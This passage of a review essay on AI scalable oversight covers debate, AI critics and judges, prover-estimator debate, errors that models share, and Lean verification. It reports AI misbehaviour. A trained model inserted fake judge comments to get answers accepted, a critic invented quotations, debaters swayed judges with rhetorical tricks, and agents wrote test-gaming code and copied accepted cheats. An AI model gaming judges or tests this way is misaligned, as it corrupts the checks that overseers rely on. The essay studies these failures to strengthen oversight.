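*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews two more encouraging results from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who could not see the story. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found that AI critiques helped people find flaws in AI-written code, though the critiques also included some made-up problems. But the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can see the story, which suggests that some of the advantage came from the debaters' quotations from it. Code reviewers can already see the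 code, so they need help checking it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate in five experiments with 507 human judges. The questions covered ten little-known topics in science and technology. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

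Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. It did not improve after consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Weighted voting by groups of judges raised accuracy the most, from 45.8% to 65.3%. These gains are real, but random guessing would give 50%. Carro and colleagues also think the benefit carries over to related questions, but the rise they found there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance.

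Debaters can also win through rhetorical tricks. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts toward the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

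The true effect could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 points. It may also be smaller for ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They did not test debates in which both sides used tricks, though training would probably produce such debates.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

People are too slow to judge millions of training examples, so developers often use an AI judge. These judges tend to be too lenient. In *SLMJury* (2026), roughly 60% to 65% of the three best small judges' mistakes were accepting wrong answers.

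Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic corrects this. A stronger model solved programming or logic problems, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was right. They compared consultancy, in which the stronger model defended its own solution, with debate, in which a critic could agree or disagree with that solution. The score in the table averages how well the judge identified correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

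| Solver and critic / judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
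| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

A critic helped in three of the five pairings, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Those judges also checked less themselves once they had a critic's opinion to read, as developers do when they rely on an AI reviewer's list of bugs.

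With only five pairings, it is hard to separate these explanations from the models' general ability. But a developer can test both explanations before relying on a critic, by measuring whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge still checks. The critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts.

Other tests with AI judges also gave mixed results. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, possibly by chance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two AI systems work through their disagreement together instead of competing. The weakest judges did 6.3 points better with this format than with debate, while two stronger judges did about 3 to 4 points worse.

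### Training that makes errors persuasive

Training a model to satisfy a judge can make the judge much less reliable. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites Wen and colleagues (2024) as showing that training on human approval can lead a model to produce convincing but flawed answers. After such training, people can therefore catch a smaller share of the model's errors, even if it makes no more than before.

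Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the same problem with an AI judge. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker Gemini model accepted its answer. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. As training continued, the judge accepted more answers while fewer of them were right. The trained model learned to add comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by 30% of the way through training.

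*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) gives a more extreme example. Late in training, one judge accepted 99.97% of a model's wrong answers when they were complete and 97% when a length limit had cut them off.

Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, the same model in a different role, which was rewarded whenever the judge rejected an answer. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak. For comparison, they trained a model directly on the correct answers.

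| Training method | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Right answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the other two methods:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45.

Avoiding the later decline in accuracy is more useful than the slightly higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when the decline has started.

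The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, until the researchers penalized length. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge unless developers restrict it. Their limits of up to 150 words worked, but a critic may need more space to explain a subtle error.

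Researchers disagree about how much training the critic matters. Instead of training models, a research group called Arcadia Alignment used a method that takes less computation. It generated many solutions and critiques and selected the ones that did best with the judge. Adding a critic made the selected solutions more accurate on programming and formal mathematics problems. Selecting the most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference, although a test with 28 questions could easily miss a small benefit. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, a critic that did not train alongside the solver was no better than no critic. A fixed critic may be enough for a short optimization but not for long training, which gives the solver time to learn what the critic misses.

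### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

The opponent in the prime-counting example can always find the wrong half by counting the primes in it. But in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates about physics questions, with people as debaters and judges, where the flaw was harder to find. Dishonest debaters could often construct a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither knew where the flaw was.

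They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A computer can quickly show that it is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime, and splits this into the claims that it has no factor below some number X and that it has none above X. The opponent knows that at least one is false, but would have to factor the number to find out which. If the debaters keep splitting the range, the claim that reaches the judge will almost always be true.

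Spot checks help little with long arguments, as with long reports. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks 20 has a 2% chance of finding it. The judge can't reject every long argument, because honest ones can be just as long. A dishonest opponent can also insist that an honest argument has a flaw somewhere. Barnes and Christiano had no solution, and they doubted that arguments short or robust enough to check in this way could justify many important decisions.

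### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose changing what the opponent has to do. In their version, the opponent only estimates how likely each claim is to be true:

1. The prover breaks its main claim into a few smaller ones.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each of them is true.
3. The prover picks one and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right.
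4. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover gains if the estimator's probability was wrong in the direction the prover named, and it gains more when the error is larger. Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten claims, and neither side knows which one is false. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. So the prover gains very little from hiding a flaw that it can't locate itself.

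Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can do this with computing power comparable to the prover's. For an honest prover to win as well, two conditions must hold. The prover must know the right answer to every smaller claim, and its argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the smaller claims cause only a small doubt about the conclusion:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε,

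where ε is the largest chance that any one of the smaller claims is wrong, and ρ (rho) measures how sensitive the argument is. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, then ρ is 4 for the claim that most of them do. A 2% doubt about each study creates at most an 8% doubt about that claim. For a chain of ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10, so the same doubt about each step could create a 20% doubt about the conclusion.

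The method rejects arguments that are too sensitive, even when they are correct. This is reasonable if the alternative is to accept false arguments of the same form, but it could rule out many long chains of reasoning. The number of smaller claims at each step, q, also has to be small, because the proof's bound on the estimator's work grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q). That factor is 128 for two claims and over ten billion for ten.

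The original proof contained an error in the definition of stability. Three other researchers found and fixed it, and are now coauthors of the paper.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) seems to be the only test of the method so far that involved training models. Guan and Hou trained two copies of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to debate questions about long passages of text. The models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or stopped giving useful information. Guan and Hou argue that the method's incentives do not reliably produce honest behavior when models learn by trial and error. That may be right, but a model this small might also be unable to write useful claims or estimate their probabilities, so the result is weak evidence about much larger models.

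### Errors that AI models share

Debate works best on errors that at least one debater can recognize. If both debaters and the judge accept the same false statement, none of them will challenge it. A copy of the same model can still be a useful critic, since the models that Elasky and colleagues tested were better at judging solutions than at producing them. But the copy is likely to accept many of the same false statements as the model it critiques.

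Adding more AI judges often helps less than one would expect. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly the errors of AI judges were correlated within groups of the same kind of model. On one test, the correlation (ρ again, but with a different meaning) was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. If each judge is right with probability p, the chance that a second judge corrects an error by the first is

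p × (1 − ρ).

When two judges are each right 80% of the time, the chance that one is right when the other is wrong is 80% if their errors are unrelated, 24% if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.7, and 4% if it is 0.95. Groups that mixed different model families also did worse than they would have if their errors had been unrelated.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a specialized judging model was confident but wrong according to the answer key. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three general-purpose language models was the same wrong answer. Some of these may be mistakes in the answer key, but probably not all of them are.

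Models may also share errors because they find the same problems hard. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), AI judges looked for solutions that reached the right answer by a shortcut, without the reasoning the problem was meant to test. Most of the judges' remaining errors were shortcuts they had missed, typically on problems they could not solve themselves. If models do find the same problems hard, a second judge of similar ability will often miss the same shortcuts, and adding more judges of the same kind won't expose them, as with shared misses in court orders.

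### Cheating that spreads after a reviewer rejects it

AI agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's output, so an error can spread even after a checker catches it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code just to pass it, which the instructions prohibited.

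When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see their teammates' submitted code and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the shared record cheated too. Rejection helped, since far more agents copied accepted cheats. But agents could still learn how to pass the test from code labeled as rejected. Removing rejected work from the record would probably protect them better than labeling it.

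Warnings from honest agents also helped if they came early enough. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat with no warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning.

The cheating also carried over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on another problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, 39% cheated, so restarting agents between tasks may limit the spread.

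These rates may not apply to other tasks or models. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and no honest solution could pass every test. The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of an argument. An author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the rules and earlier results. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. Because the kernel checks even routine steps, it catches a false one however long or persuasive the argument is, and whether or not anyone has a reason to look for errors.

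AI has made formal verification much more practical by writing the proofs. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, entirely in Lean.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement has the intended meaning. This is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, because it can be put in one sentence about the zeta function, ζ(s): if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6 or another negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. A reader also has to check the definitions behind it, such as that of ζ. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. Loeffler and Stoll published the statement without a proof, so they had no reason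 to adjust it to fit one. They also used the library's definitions to prove a known theorem about primes, which is good evidence that the definitions are right.

A wrong definition can make a formal proof worthless. In the *Zulip Chat Archive*, which preserves discussions among Lean users, one user pointed out a problem with the definitions in another's formalization of the Riemann hypothesis. The author admitted to not having fully understood how Lean handles restrictions on a function's inputs. The author then posted a new version and wrote that it compiled cleanly and had no gaps, but compiling cleanly doesn't establish that the definitions are right.

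For most software, the specification is harder to check than a famous mathematical statement. Suppose a programmer proves that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order, but forgets to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list also satisfies that specification, and the proof checker's kernel would accept a proof of this because it only checks proofs against the specification as written.

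According to Lean's website, Amazon's cloud division uses the Lean programming language to verify Cedar, its system for deciding who may access what. Engineers write a model of Cedar in Lean and prove that the model has certain security properties. They then test the model against the software customers use, because the proof applies only to the model. A similar proof could rule out the missing permission check in the invoice function, but only if the specification included the access rule.
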